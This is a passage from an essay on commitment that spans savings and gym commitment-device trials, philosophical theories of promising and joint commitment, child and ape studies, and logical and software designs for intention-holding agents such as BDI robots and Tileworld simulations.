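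Bad luck could explain some of the defaults, but it doesn't easily explain most of them. More than half came immediately after people opened the account, and most people either stopped at once or completed the whole plan. If illness or lost income had been the main cause, more people would probably have stopped partway through. John also estimated how well people with inconsistent preferences understood their own temptations. Those who seemed to understand them better were less likely to sign up and, if they did, less likely to default. This is consistent with many clients having made Rosa's mistake, but the survey measured their self-knowledge only roughly, by asking how they would be tempted to use ten restaurant vouchers.

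John compared these results with those of other trials, some of which appear here:

| Device | Took it up | Followed through |
|---|---|---|
| Locked savings account, first trial | 28% | 50% made another deposit |
| Locked savings account, John's trial | 42% | 21% made another deposit |
| Instalment account with a fine | 27% | 45% completed the plan |
| Deposit lost if the smoker fails a nicotine test | 11% | 35% passed |
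| Pledge never to go 14 days without visiting the gym | 12% | 63% kept it |
| Data-entry contract that halves pay if the worker misses a target | 36% | 97% met the target |

The data-entry workers probably did so well because they chose modest targets and the researchers set a large penalty. Their success is weak evidence that they felt bound by their targets, since nearly anyone would work to avoid losing half a day's pay.

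### Contracts to exercise less

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, found reason to doubt that people who accept a restriction with no other benefit foresee that they will need it. They gave 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between $80 outright and $80 only if they went at least 12 times in the next four weeks. Almost half (49%) chose the conditional payment. The share was 64% when the target was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16. Randomly assigning people to the 12-visit contract increased their attendance by about 3.5 visits.

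Carrera and colleagues then offered people $80 on condition that they went to the gym *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% accepted. About half of those who took a contract to exercise more also took one to exercise less. It is hard to think of a weakness of will that would give someone reason to take both. The researchers found no sign that people had misread "fewer" as "more". They suggest that people misjudge what a conditional offer is worth, or feel some pressure to say yes.

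Random errors can make a device look more popular than it is. Suppose that 5% of people want a contract, and that everyone has a 10% chance of choosing wrongly. Of every 1,000 people, 45 of the 50 who want it will take it, but so will 95 of the 950 who don't. Take-up will be 14%, and about two thirds of the takers will have made a mistake. Opening a bank account takes more effort than ticking a box, so such errors may matter less in the savings trials. But if some people agreed out of politeness or haste, that would help explain why so many opened an account and never used it again.

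The same study contains better evidence that people foresee their reversals. Suppose a member expects to go to the gym eight times. If the researchers offer to pay her an extra dollar per visit, she should value the offer at about $8. If she values it at more, the excess indicates how much she wants to make herself go more often. On average, members valued an additional visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00. Random errors would tend to cancel out in this average, whereas they inflate a low take-up rate. Members still overestimated how often they would go, so they only partly foresaw their problem.

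When the researchers told people about this overestimation and showed them their past attendance, fewer of them wanted contracts to exercise more. This is sensible, because someone who realises she may miss the target even with $80 at stake also realises she may lose the $80. The researchers estimate that those who took the contracts were worse off by about $8 to $19 each on average. Some lost the money, and others put off going and then crammed in visits near the end.

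### Declining and failing

Most people in the bank trials declined the devices. Some may not have noticed that their preferences reverse, while others may have noticed but feared losing money if their income fell. A smoker who had firmly resolved to quit might also decline the deposit contract because she thought she didn't need it. Low take-up therefore shows that people are often unwilling to risk money to change their later options, but it is poor evidence that they are unwilling to commit themselves.

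Default also does not show that a person made no commitment. Someone who agreed to save and then fell behind may have been committed but weak-willed, like Zoe with her steak burgers, or she may have wanted the savings only while the marketer was in her house. Her bank balance would be the same either way.

### Commitments without a penalty

A soft commitment carries no penalty, so a person can drop it whenever she likes. It is closer to true commitment than one backed by a fine, because if she keeps it when she would rather not, a change in her incentives can't be the reason.

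Both savings trials included people who made plans that nothing enforced, who can be compared with those offered a commitment device. In the first trial, marketers visited some clients, helped them set a savings goal and wrote it on a certificate, but did not offer them the locked account. These clients' savings grew by 124 pesos more than the control group's, compared with 411 pesos more for those selected for the offer of the account. Both the 124 pesos and the gap between the two groups could be due to chance. The difference is clearer in the share of people who increased their savings by over a fifth, which was 6.4 percentage points higher among those selected for the offer than among those who had only written down a goal.

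In John's trial, the control group received help with a savings plan and a free ordinary account. The median goal was 2,400 pesos, but the control group saved an average of 27 pesos. Offering people with the same sort of plan an account with fines for missed instalments raised savings by 429 pesos. An unenforced plan achieved almost nothing. But these people had made their plans at a bank marketer's suggestion, and some may never have resolved to carry them out. The same caution applies to the smokers' control group. More than half of that group predicted that they would quit within six months, but only about one in ten passed the test at that point.

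Soft commitments have done much better in a retirement scheme called Save More Tomorrow, which Ashraf and colleagues describe. Employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into their pensions. Those who joined went from saving 3.5% of their income to 13.6% over 40 months, though people who chose to join may have been unusually keen savers. Giné and colleagues point out that employees could leave by filling in a form. If they did nothing, the contributions continued, whereas John's savers had to act every week to keep to their plans. Inertia therefore helped keep people in the pension plan and helped make the savings plans fail, and both results could have happened even if nobody felt bound.

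John's trial also provides a more favourable test. The marketer came back to collect the opening deposit a week after clients signed the contract. Clients had nothing at stake until they paid, yet 114 of the 159 who had signed up for the instalment account did so, as did 92 of the 116 who had signed up for the locked one. Many no doubt still wanted the account, but they had also given their word to the marketer who came to collect. This makes them more like Vanberg's promisers than like people who had only made a private decision.

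## Evidence on how commitment arises

In Vanberg's experiment, anonymous participants often gave up €4 to keep a promise to a stranger. They were adults with long experience of making promises, so their behaviour does not show how they became disposed to keep them. People may first learn to commit themselves to others and only later make private resolutions. Alternatively, as Bratman's work suggests, commitment may begin with a single agent who has too little time and attention to keep reconsidering what to do.

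### From reporting to pledging

Pettit (2015), in *The Birth of Ethics*, imagines a community whose members use language only to report facts, such as where the berries are ripe. They have no notion of obligation and care mainly about themselves and their kin. But they need to rely on one another, and if someone keeps misleading her neighbours, they soon stop telling her anything useful. Pettit argues that such people would almost inevitably start making commitments. He wants to show that commitment and morality could arise from ordinary motives, much as economists explain money by imagining a society that barters. He does not claim that the events he describes ever happened.

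Suppose Maya tells Oskar that she intends to help him move house on Saturday, but then stays at home. How badly this reflects on her depends on how she told him.

She might have said, "I think I'm planning to help you." That is a *report*, in which she describes her own mind as she might describe somebody else's. If she didn't come, she could say either that she had mistaken a vague feeling of goodwill for an intention, or that she had intended to come but changed her mind on Friday.

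If she said "I intend to help you", she *avowed* the intention. She can still say that she changed her mind, but she can't plausibly say that she misread it, because she wasn't relying on evidence about herself. She had thought about the reasons for helping, decided to help, and was stating her own decision.

If she said "You can count on me, I'll be there", she *pledged* the intention and gave up the second excuse as well. The only excuse she has left is a practical one, such as a broken leg.

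| What Maya says | "I misread my own mind" | "I changed my mind" | "I broke my leg" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report: "I think I'm planning to help" | Available | Available | Available |
| Avowal: "I intend to help" | Given up | Available | Available |
| Pledge: "You can count on me" | Given up | Given up | Available |

Giving up excuses makes Maya easier to believe. Suppose she would lose favours worth 100 if she failed Oskar without an excuse, and having him rely on her is worth 20 to her. If she has a 5% chance of staying at home without a good excuse, her expected loss from a pledge is 5, so the pledge is worth making. If the chance is 50%, her expected loss is 50, and she would do better to say only that she thinks she is planning to come. Oskar can work this out too, so he has more reason to trust a pledge than a report.

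Pettit thinks people can pledge intentions but not beliefs. Maya can avow the belief that Oskar's sofa will fit through the door, but she can't pledge to go on believing it, because beliefs have to respond to evidence and measuring the sofa might prove her wrong. She can't pledge a preference either. If she came to hate lifting furniture and turned up only to keep her word, she would no longer prefer moving house to staying in bed.

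But she would still *intend* to help. Perhaps she offered because she expected a sunny day with friends, but on Saturday it rains and the friends cancel. Her pledge has given her a new motive for going, which is to show that people can rely on her word, and a new motive can sustain an existing intention. In his lecture notes, *Minds that speak form commitments and community*, Pettit adds that she can foresee this when she makes the pledge. Because she cares about her reputation, she can be confident that she will go even if the other attractions disappear. Pettit suggests that people who say they pledge religious or political beliefs are really pledging an intention, such as to treat a certain text as authoritative.

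At this stage nobody needs to feel bound. Pettit compares a pledge to a side bet and calls it a commitment only in the game theorist's sense. Maya's reputation gives her the same kind of incentive as the fine in Rosa's savings account. An agent that acted only on its desires could make and keep pledges if it cared about its reputation, which some machines may not.

In a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll, Pettit describes how people might go further. If Oskar has doubts on Friday, he can urge Maya on by telling her that she is up to it. If she then lets him down, he is more likely to tell her that she *could have* come than to give up on her and lose a useful friend. Telling her this treats her as someone still worth urging, which Pettit takes to be what it means to hold a person responsible. Maya can then hold herself responsible in the same way, and so treat herself as bound.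 If she resolves to vote but stays at home on election day, she reproaches herself as she would reproach somebody else.

Pettit's account is weakest where it moves from commitments to others to commitments to oneself, because of the old doubt about whether promises to oneself can bind. The account could explain why people feel bound by private resolutions, if habits they learned with others carry over, but it does not show that they are right to feel bound.

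### Owing it to someone

Pettit explains what Maya loses by breaking her pledge, but at first he doesn't explain what entitles Oskar to complain. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert begins with that entitlement. In *Joint Commitment* (2015), she describes Sophia, who decides to have lunch at Cafe Rosso, absent-mindedly walks the other way, and is annoyed with herself when she notices. Gilbert thinks Sophia has made a mistake even if she chose the cafe on a whim, because her decision still stood. But Sophia could have cancelled it at any moment without asking anyone.

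Two people make a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other, and both know this. If Maya says "Shall we move your things on Saturday?" and Oskar says "Yes, let's", they have made a joint commitment. Neither can cancel the plan alone unless they have some special understanding.

When two people commit to doing something together, each gains the standing to demand that the other do their part, and to rebuke them if they don't. A robber with a gun can order you to hand over your money, but he has no such standing. Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, gives the example of Marta and José, who are walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta can call him to account, whereas it is not obvious that a passer-by can. They owe it to each other to go on even if neither wants to get there, and Marta is planning to start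 a quarrel on the way and José to complain about his knee. Gilbert does not regard this as a moral obligation, since people who agree to do something wicked together owe it to each other to do their parts, even though morally they should refuse.

The doubt about self-promises doesn't apply to Gilbert's account, because Maya can't release herself from something she and Oskar created together. The account also describes how people bind themselves to each other better than Pettit's side bet does. But Gilbert analyses a concept that adults already have, and someone might feel and act committed without having that concept.

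Michael, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, argues that people often feel committed without having made an agreement. In one example, Polly and Pam smoke together on a balcony every afternoon, though they have never agreed to. One day Pam waits and Polly doesn't come. Polly may feel that she owes Pam an explanation, and more so if they have done this for three years rather than three weeks, or if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to get there. Bonalumi, Isella and Michael (2019) asked people to imagine themselves in Pam's place. Participants expected to be more annoyed, and thought an apology more appropriate, when the shared habit was longer or the waiting person had made more effort.

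Gilbert would probably say that Polly has made no commitment of the will. She discusses someone who brings food to a homeless person so regularly that the person comes to rely on it. The giver may have a moral duty to continue, but never decided to. Michael is interested in the feeling of commitment, whatever its source. On his definition, Polly has a sense of commitment to the extent that she is motivated to turn up by signs that Pam expects her and may be relying on her. The definition covers a man who picks up a ball while tidying, sees his dog bound over, and feels obliged to play fetch. It also covers people who feel committed to a robot, even if they would deny that the robot expects anything.

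This breadth makes the sense of commitment easier to study, but it also means that having one is weak evidence that a person has bound herself. Polly may go out to the balcony because she dislikes disappointing people, which is an ordinary desire. Her thought that she owes Pam an apology is better evidence, because it concerns what she has done and not just how Pam will feel.

### What children do

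*The Developmental Origins of Commitment* (Michael and Székely, 2018) reviews evidence that children begin to act committed long before they understand obligation. This suggests that people can act committed without first mastering Gilbert's concept.

In an experiment by Gräfenhain and colleagues (2009), an adult played games with 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. With some children she first agreed to play together, and with others she simply joined in. Then she abruptly stopped. The three-year-olds protested or tried to bring her back more often if she had agreed to play. The two-year-olds reacted much the same way whether she had agreed or not.

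Michael and Székely point out that the two-year-olds protested in both conditions as much as the three-year-olds did after an agreement. The older children had apparently learned when *not* to protest, so the difference between the age groups may not mean that children come to understand commitment at about three. Michael and Székely suggest that infants start by expecting everyone to help them get what they want, since their parents usually do, and gradually learn from experience whom to expect help from and when. On this view, a two-year-old's protest shows that she wants her playmate back, and perhaps that she feels entitled to have her back, but not that she thinks the playmate has broken an agreement.

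Gräfenhain and colleagues also tempted 30 three-year-olds and 30 four-year-olds away from a game with an adult. According to Michael and Székely, children who had agreed to play were less likely to leave, and those who did leave were more likely to acknowledge it, for instance by looking back at the adult. This is better evidence of commitment than the protests, which come from children who have just lost something they wanted. The children who look back are getting what they want but still act as if leaving requires some acknowledgment, though they may only be worried that the adult will be cross.

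Children also seem to care whether a partner asks before leaving. Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019) had a puppet abandon a game it had agreed to play with three- and five-year-olds. The children protested less when the puppet asked to stop and they agreed than when it left without asking. They lost their partner either way, so disappointment alone does not easily explain the difference. The result fits Gilbert's claim that the parties to a joint commitment have to cancel it together.

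The best evidence that young children treat their own word as binding comes from *Young Children Mostly Keep, and Expect Others to Keep, Their Promises* (Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello, 2017), which reports three experiments with 278 three- and five-year-olds. Children who had promised to carry on with a cleaning task cleaned for longer than those who had made no promise, and mentioned their obligation more often. They also cleaned for longer than children who had only been reminded to clean, so the promise did more than remind them of the task. A wish to please the adult could explain some of the extra cleaning, but it explains less well why the children talked about having to do it.

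Yet much older children have trouble judging broken agreements in stories. Mant and Perner (1988) told children aged five to ten about Peter and Fiona, who talk about going swimming. In one version they agree to meet, and in the other they don't, because Fiona thinks her parents won't let her go. Her parents then do let her, and she goes to the pool to find Peter. In both versions Peter stays at home and Fiona is disappointed. Only the oldest group, with an average age of nine and a half, thought Peter naughtier when he had agreed to come. Of the 46 six-year-olds, 22 called him naughty in both versions and 11 rated him neutral in both. Astington (1988) likewise found that children under nine did not understand when a promise creates a commitment.

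The stories may just be harder, since a child has to keep track of what Fiona believed and whether Peter knew it. Even so, children seem to keep promises and complain about deserters years before they can say what makes a broken promise wrong. This counts against the view that they act committed because they have mastered the concept. It fits Pettit's view that the practice comes before the moral concept, but not his account of how the practice begins. His speakers calculate what they stand to lose, and a three-year-old with a cleaning cloth is probably not protecting her reputation in that way. According to a review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pettit and the psychologist Michael Tomasello differ over how much altruism to assume at the start. Pettit deliberately assumes self-interested speakers, reasoning that if even they would come to make commitments, kinder creatures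 would do so more easily.

### What apes do

Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) compared children aged 18 to 24 months with three young chimpanzees. Each played games and solved problems with an adult human, who stopped partway through. Every child tried at least once to get the adult to start again, for example by gesturing to him, but none of the chimpanzees did. Three chimpanzees is a very small sample, and they might have behaved differently with another chimpanzee. The children's efforts also do not show that they thought the adult owed them anything, since children of that age don't yet distinguish a partner who agreed to play from one who just joined in.

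Bonobos and chimpanzees often seem to take leave of a partner before ending a shared activity. Heesen and colleagues (2021) analysed more than 1,200 bouts of play and grooming and found that bonobos exchanged looks or signals before ending 92% of their bouts, and chimpanzees before ending 86%. If looking back at a partner is evidence of commitment in a three-year-old, it should be at least some evidence of commitment in a bonobo. But breaking off without warning might alarm the partner, so a signal could be useful for preventing a fight whether or not the animal feels bound. These observations also include no counterpart to children's talk of obligation.

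*Philip Pettit, When Minds Converse* (O'Madagain 2026) reviews a later book in which Pettit argues that conversation gave people their capacity for judgement as well as for commitment. For example, speakers who disagree about where the deer are have to look for evidence before they can hunt together. O'Madagain and colleagues tested this idea by giving three- and five-year-olds conflicting clues about where to find a marble. Three-year-olds who saw both clues themselves went with the second. They were much more likely to check again if they had seen one clue and then watched another child choose a different place. Great apes, by contrast, checked when their own clues conflicted but largely ignored a partner who disagreed.

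O'Madagain concludes that there may be several routes to judgement, and that young children take the one through social pressure. The experiment did not test commitment, so it is relevant here only by analogy. Still, it gives a reason not to infer that a capacity must come from conversation just because human children acquire it that way. A solitary hunter benefits from double-checking where its prey is, and might also benefit from sticking to a plan.

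### Planning alone

Bratman's point about the drawbacks of reconsidering applies even to someone who is alone. In Michael's example, Frank has chosen the cinema over the theatre, and his decision achieves nothing if he deliberates between them again when he has to pick a metro line. Michael thinks that the main function of commitment is to protect longer-term goals from passing impulses, which is useful even to someone who never meets another person.

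He lists conditions under which an agent should be slower to reconsider a plan, including having little time, needing to concentrate on the task, having been confident in the original plan, and having built further plans on it. Most of the conditions could apply to a man building a shelter alone in a wood, and only one, that others are relying on the plan, requires other people. The navigation experiment roughly fits this, since players were more persistent in company but many kept their goal when alone.

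Michael cites experiments in which rats and pigeons became more motivated to finish a sequence of actions as they neared its end. He suggests that this tendency may be a basic mechanism by which people also resist reconsidering their plans, which would mean that persistence does not need a social origin such as a promise.

Pettit's account seems to need some of this planning capacity from the start. Maya can sensibly pledge on Monday to help on Saturday only if she can keep an intention for five days and protect it from passing moods. Creatures that quickly forgot their plans would break so many pledges that nobody would trust them. Promising therefore more plausibly builds on the capacity to plan than creates it.

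But limited planning capacity does not explain why people reproach themselves for not sticking to a plan. Frank has a good reason not to dither between metro lines, and if he dithers anyway, he has been inefficient but need not feel that he has let anybody down. The thought of having gone back on something is easier to explain if people learned it in dealings with others, whom they could let down. Michael, who mostly treats social commitment as building on individual commitment, speculates that social commitment also shapes individual commitment, because having to coordinate with others trains people to form and keep plans of their own.

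On the present evidence, I think persistence probably comes from planning, and the sense of being bound probably comes from dealings with other people. The evidence for the second claim is indirect, because these experiments all involve a partner and none follows the same children from their first promises to their first private resolutions. Pettit would have the order wrong if children reproached themselves for breaking private resolutions before they treated promises to others as binding.

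## Artificial agents built to hold intentions

In the late 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers took up Bratman's planning theory because they faced an acute version of the problem it addressed. They wanted machines with slow processors to carry out long tasks in a changing world without working out from scratch at every moment what to do next. To build such a machine, they had to specify exactly when it should keep or abandon a goal.

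### When an agent may drop a goal

The best-known specification dates from 1990. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, treat an intention as a special kind of "persistent goal". Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition, which in slightly simplified notation is:

P-GOAL(x, p) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ∧ BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬CHOOSE(x, LATER p) )

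Suppose x is a delivery robot and p means that a certain parcel is in room 212. The first clause means that the robot believes the parcel isn't there yet. The second means that the parcel gets there later in every future the robot has chosen to aim at. The symbol □ means "always", so □¬p means that p will never be true. The third clause means that before the robot stops aiming at p, it must come to believe either that the parcel is in room 212 or that it never will be.

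The first two clauses would fit anyone who wants something she doesn't have, and only the third expresses commitment. In a companion chapter, *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque explain that they specify an agent's commitment to a goal by stating when the agent can drop it.

On this theory, an agent intends an *action* when it has the persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that it was about to do it. This rules out accidents. If the robot backs into the doorbell of room 212, it has rung the bell but hasn't carried out an intention to ring it.

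### Fanatical or empty

Cohen and Levesque call an agent fanatical if it can drop a goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, objects that this definition is far too strong. In his example, Joe intends to go to Mars, then realises that he doesn't want to suffer through the training. He believes neither that he has been to Mars nor that he could never get there, so the definition does not let him give up. Cohen and Levesque also allow a goal to depend on a reason, and an agent can drop the goal when the reason lapses. But Joe's reason was to get into the history books as a pioneer, and he may still want that, in which case he still cannot drop the goal.

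Singh argues that the obvious remedy, letting Joe drop the goal when pursuing it takes too many resources, makes commitment empty. Joe would then keep an intention only as long as it was worthwhile, which a rational agent would do anyway. He would also have to constantly work out whether Mars was still worthwhile, which having an intention was supposed to spare him.

Singh's solution treats commitment as an amount of effort, which the agent sets equal to the expected benefit when it forms the intention. Suppose the robot judges the delivery to be worth 30 minutes of its time. It spends 12 minutes finding that one corridor is closed and another 10 finding a locked door. After these 22 minutes, it keeps looking for a way through without reconsidering whether the delivery is worth the effort. It reconsiders only when it has spent well over 30 minutes or has tried every safe, low-effort route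 it knows. Then it either drops the intention or renews it with a new allowance. Singh also derives from this account the principle that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends.

The repair does give the original decision an influence that a fresh calculation would not, because an old estimate governs what the robot does later. Oddly, though, a robot that used up its allowance a metre from the door would stop to reconsider just when finishing would take little effort. It would presumably decide to go on, so the only harm is one unnecessary deliberation.

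Singh later also found logical faults in the 1990 theory, which Creel and colleagues try to correct. One is that the theory doesn't let an agent intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. To intend a knock, a robot must believe that it has not just knocked, so it can't intend a second knock right after the first. They solve this by tying each action to an expected outcome. A lumberjack who swings an axe twice intends a deeper cut the second time, so the two intentions differ. Another fault is that, under certain assumptions, a persistent goal must come true even if the agent does nothing to achieve it. In response, they add the assumption that agents do not put things off forever.

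### A robot and a closed corridor

While logicians worked on definitions, engineers built programs, called BDI agents, around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe these three as the agent's informational, motivational and deliberative states. Software for air traffic control, telecommunications networks and space vehicles was proving very expensive to write and maintain by conventional methods, and they hoped BDI agents would make it easier to build.

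A belief in such a program is an entry in a store of information, and an intention is an entry in a list of plans. In lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) divide the agent's reasoning into deliberation, which decides what to achieve and produces intentions, and means-ends reasoning, which decides how to achieve it and produces plans. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes an early design by Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack that runs these processes in a loop. Suppose the delivery robot uses such a loop. It intends to deliver the parcel to room 212 by noon and to take the east corridor, but at 11:40 it finds the corridor closed.

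1. The robot updates its beliefs. The corridor is closed, so it can't carry out its intention to go that way.
2. Its intention to deliver the parcel still stands and now lacks a means. The means-ends reasoner searches a library of stored plans and finds two, a footbridge on the third floor and a path through the car park.
3. Other options come up too. The battery is at 60%, and the robot could go and recharge. A filter compares each option with the robot's existing intentions and discards this one, because a robot that recharged now would miss the noon deadline.
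4. The robot deliberates between the options that remain and chooses the footbridge, which becomes a new intention.
5. It takes the first step towards the lift, and the loop starts again.

The robot changed its route without reconsidering whether to deliver the parcel. Its intention to deliver also determined what it reasoned about, so it looked for routes and ignored the charger.

### Three ways of being committed

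The loop leaves open how long an intention should survive bad news. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, define three strategies. Whereas Cohen and Levesque built intentions out of beliefs and goals, Rao and Georgeff treat them as a third basic state. They picture the future as a tree whose branches include the agent's choices, and something is still possible if it comes about on at least one branch. With p again for the intended result, the strategies are:

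- *Blind*: keep intending p until you believe p.
- *Single-minded*: keep intending p until you believe p, or no longer believe that p is possible.
- *Open-minded*: keep intending p until you believe p, or no longer have p as a goal.

The closed corridor does not separate them, because the robot can still get to room 212 by the footbridge. Worse news does:

| What the robot learns | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
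|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor is closed, but the footbridge is open | Keeps the intention | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Builders have walled off room 212 for good | Keeps it | May drop it | May drop it |
| The recipient no longer wants the parcel, so delivering it is no longer one of the robot's goals | Keeps it | Keeps it | May drop it |

The open-minded robot may give up on the walled-off room because in this logic an agent cannot have a goal it believes is unachievable. The single-minded robot delivers a parcel that nobody wants, because delivery is still possible.

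Rao and Georgeff also assume that no intention lasts forever. From this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, and that it will actually have succeeded if its beliefs are true. They concede that the result is less useful than one would like, since it holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. The proof also doesn't apply to a real robot that, facing a new wall, would go on trying until its battery ran out, because its intention never lapses as the axioms require.

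They also allow mixtures, and single out an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. Once such a robot has chosen the footbridge, it won't look for a better route, which saves a lot of deliberation. But if the recipient cancels the order when the robot is halfway up in the lift, the strategy, taken literally, has the robot abandon the delivery and still cross the bridge, which Singh's principle about means and ends forbids.

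### Bold and cautious agents

The best strategy depends on the agent's environment, which researchers have studied with a simulation called Tileworld. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes keep appearing. Its inventors meant it as an abstract version of a robot delivering messages in an office. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified version to compare agents that differed in how often they reconsidered. Cautious agents deliberated again at every time step, bold agents did so only when they had finished what they were doing, and others fell in between. According to Cariani's summary, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

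A rough calculation with the delivery robot shows why, and also why the cost of thinking matters. Suppose that every recipient is ten steps away, each step takes a minute, and recipients sometimes leave before their parcels arrive. The bold robot thinks once and walks to the door. The cautious robot thinks before every step, and if it notices that the recipient has gone, it starts on another delivery ten steps away. The table gives the average number of successful deliveries per hour:

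| | 1% of recipients leave each minute | 20% leave each minute |
|---|---|---|
| Bold, thinking takes 6 seconds | 5.4 | 0.6 |
| Cautious, thinking takes 6 seconds | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Bold, thinking takes 1 minute | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Cautious, thinking takes 1 minute | 2.7 | 0.1 |

When thinking is quick, the cautious robot does slightly worse than the bold robot in the stable building and almost twice as well in the unstable one. When thinking takes as long as walking, the bold robot does better in both, because the cautious one takes so long over each delivery that the recipient has nearly always left.

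This supports Bratman's view that stable intentions are valuable because time and attention are limited. It also shows that their value has little to do with honouring a decision. If deliberation could be made fast enough, a designer would have no reason to make the robot bold, except perhaps to help others predict what it would do.

### Noticing a better option

Reconsidering at fixed intervals is crude, since a change in circumstances is a better reason to reconsider than the passing of time. The early design that Cariani describes therefore includes an override, which can return a discarded option to deliberation. If you have booked a trip to New York to see a musical and your favourite artist announces a concert near your home on the same night, the override would put the concert back under consideration, though you might still choose the musical.

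It is hard to decide what should trigger the override. The test has to take much less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. It therefore can't compare how desirable the options are overall, because deliberation does that. It also has to be wrong sometimes, because if deliberation chose every option the test let through, deliberation would be unnecessary.

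In Tileworld, Pollack and Marc Ringuette triggered the override whenever a new hole was worth more than the current one by some fixed number of points. This rule works only where every option has a score. Other researchers treated the problem as reasoning about reasoning, in which the agent estimates whether deliberating would be worthwhile. Cariani finds that one of these programs compares the distance to the current hole with a figure based on the agent's position and the number of new holes. He sees no reason to call this more than a quick test of the surroundings.

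Cariani's proposal generalises the Tileworld rule. An option's desirability depends on several factors, some of which an agent can often assess with almost no computation. The override should reopen a decision when an alternative is much better than the current intention on at least one of these factors, and each factor can have its own threshold. Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel of urgency 4 to a room 60 metres away. Its thresholds are 3 points for urgency and 40 metres for distance. A new request arrives with urgency 9, which is 5 points higher, so the robot deliberates. It may well decide against the new job, for example because the destination is two kilometres away.

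Suppose the new request has urgency 6 and is 25 metres away. It is 2 points more urgent and 35 metres closer, but the robot ignores it because neither difference reaches its threshold. Lower thresholds would catch this case but would also interrupt the robot more often. Cariani has not tested the rule in simulations and says that such tests are urgently needed, so nobody yet knows whether the rule loses more through such oversights than it saves in thinking time.

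He also thinks it hardly matters to someone designing an agent whether intentions are really complexes of beliefs and desires, as Humeans hold, because intentions do a different job in the program from mere desires and deserve a separate component either way. That seems right about design, and it means that the success of BDI programs is no evidence against the Humean view.

### Commitments that one agent owes another

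So far the robot's commitments have been internal, and only its own program depends on them. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, calls these psychological commitments and distinguishes them from social ones. In a social commitment, a debtor owes something to a creditor. If a shipping company commits to a merchant to deliver a package to a customer, the company is the debtor and the merchant is the creditor. The customer gets the package but is not a party to the commitment.

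Social commitments are usually conditional. In a protocol for automated trading, a seller's offer might create the commitment "if you accept these terms, I will supply the goods". When the buyer accepts, the seller owes the goods outright. The seller discharges the commitment by supplying them and violates it by never doing so. Such commitments are normally made within an organisation, such as eBay, which might penalise a seller that doesn't deliver.

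After the parties make a commitment, the debtor can cancel it or delegate it to a new debtor, and the creditor can release the debtor or assign the claim to someone else. The delivery robot, for example, could hand its parcel to another robot, which would then owe the delivery. But a seller that cancels after the buyer has accepted fails to comply with the protocol, just as it would by doing nothing. This is close to Gilbert's view that a party to a joint commitment cannot end it alone.

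Cohen and Levesque had hoped to derive commitments between agents from internal ones, by making one agent's intentions depend on its beliefs about another's. Singh rejects this approach, arguing that social commitments can exist whatever the parties believe or intend. For example, a seller whose software has lost all record of an order still owes the goods. This is a great advantage in trade, because the buyer can check whether the seller complied without knowing how the seller's program works. But it also means that an agent can have a social commitment without treating itself as bound by anything.

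### A standing mandate

Agents can now use language models to propose plans that no programmer put in a library, but how an agent should hold intentions over time remains an open question. Ferreira (2026) argues in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that most current agents still act only when something external, such as a user's request or a schedule, triggers them. He also notes that a language model can reason fluently without maintaining lasting commitments.

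Ferreira's design gives an assistant standing commitments and adds two things to the BDI tradition. One is what he calls an activation gate, which determines when to act by weighing the situation against the assistant's commitments, authority and uncertainty. It can lead the assistant to act, ask, wait or deliberately do nothing. In his example, an assistant that watches over a user's work, messages and health receives a critical warning from a system at work, several family messages about a school event, and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. Normally the warning should come first, but if the messages reported that the user's child was on the way to hospital, they should come first and the warning could go to a colleague. Ferreira adds the gate because under Cohen and Levesque's rule the assistant would keep all its goals in both cases, and the rule would not settle which to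 act on.

Ferreira's other addition is that the user can revoke the assistant's mandate. Revocation ends the assistant's authority to act for the user, even if the assistant believes that its goal is unachieved and still possible. A single-minded agent would carry on, and an open-minded one would stop only if the revocation also removed the goal. Ferreira's condition is therefore separate from theirs, and it depends on someone other than the agent. Ferreira presents this as a theory and reports no experiments, so it remains to be seen whether a language model would respect such a gate, or a revocation, over weeks of use.

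### Whether a rule can bind

If a programmer gave the desire-driven program in the restaurant experiment a record of its current target and the single-minded rule, the program would continue to its original restaurant every time. It would be more persistent than any group of people tested, but it would not treat its earlier choice as binding.

BDI agents have slightly more than a stored target. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent that intends something also believes that it intends it and has the goal of intending it. The delivery robot therefore represents its own commitment, which binding itself presumably requires. But none of the three strategies uses this belief. The robot keeps its intention until a condition for dropping it is met, whether or not it regards its earlier decision as a reason to continue.

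The robot also cannot go back on a decision as the drinker can. If it abandoned the delivery too early, it would have malfunctioned. The axioms would no longer describe it, and nothing in its program would mark this as a lapse.

A designer could add that by borrowing from Singh and recording the robot as both debtor and creditor of its own commitments. If the robot dropped a goal without good reason, the record would show a violation for it to explain or make up for. This would be closer to binding than anything in the early designs, though it raises the old doubt about promises to oneself. But if the designer attached a penalty to each violation and the robot kept its commitments to avoid the penalty, it would be in the same position as Rosa with her savings account.

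## Tests of commitment in language models

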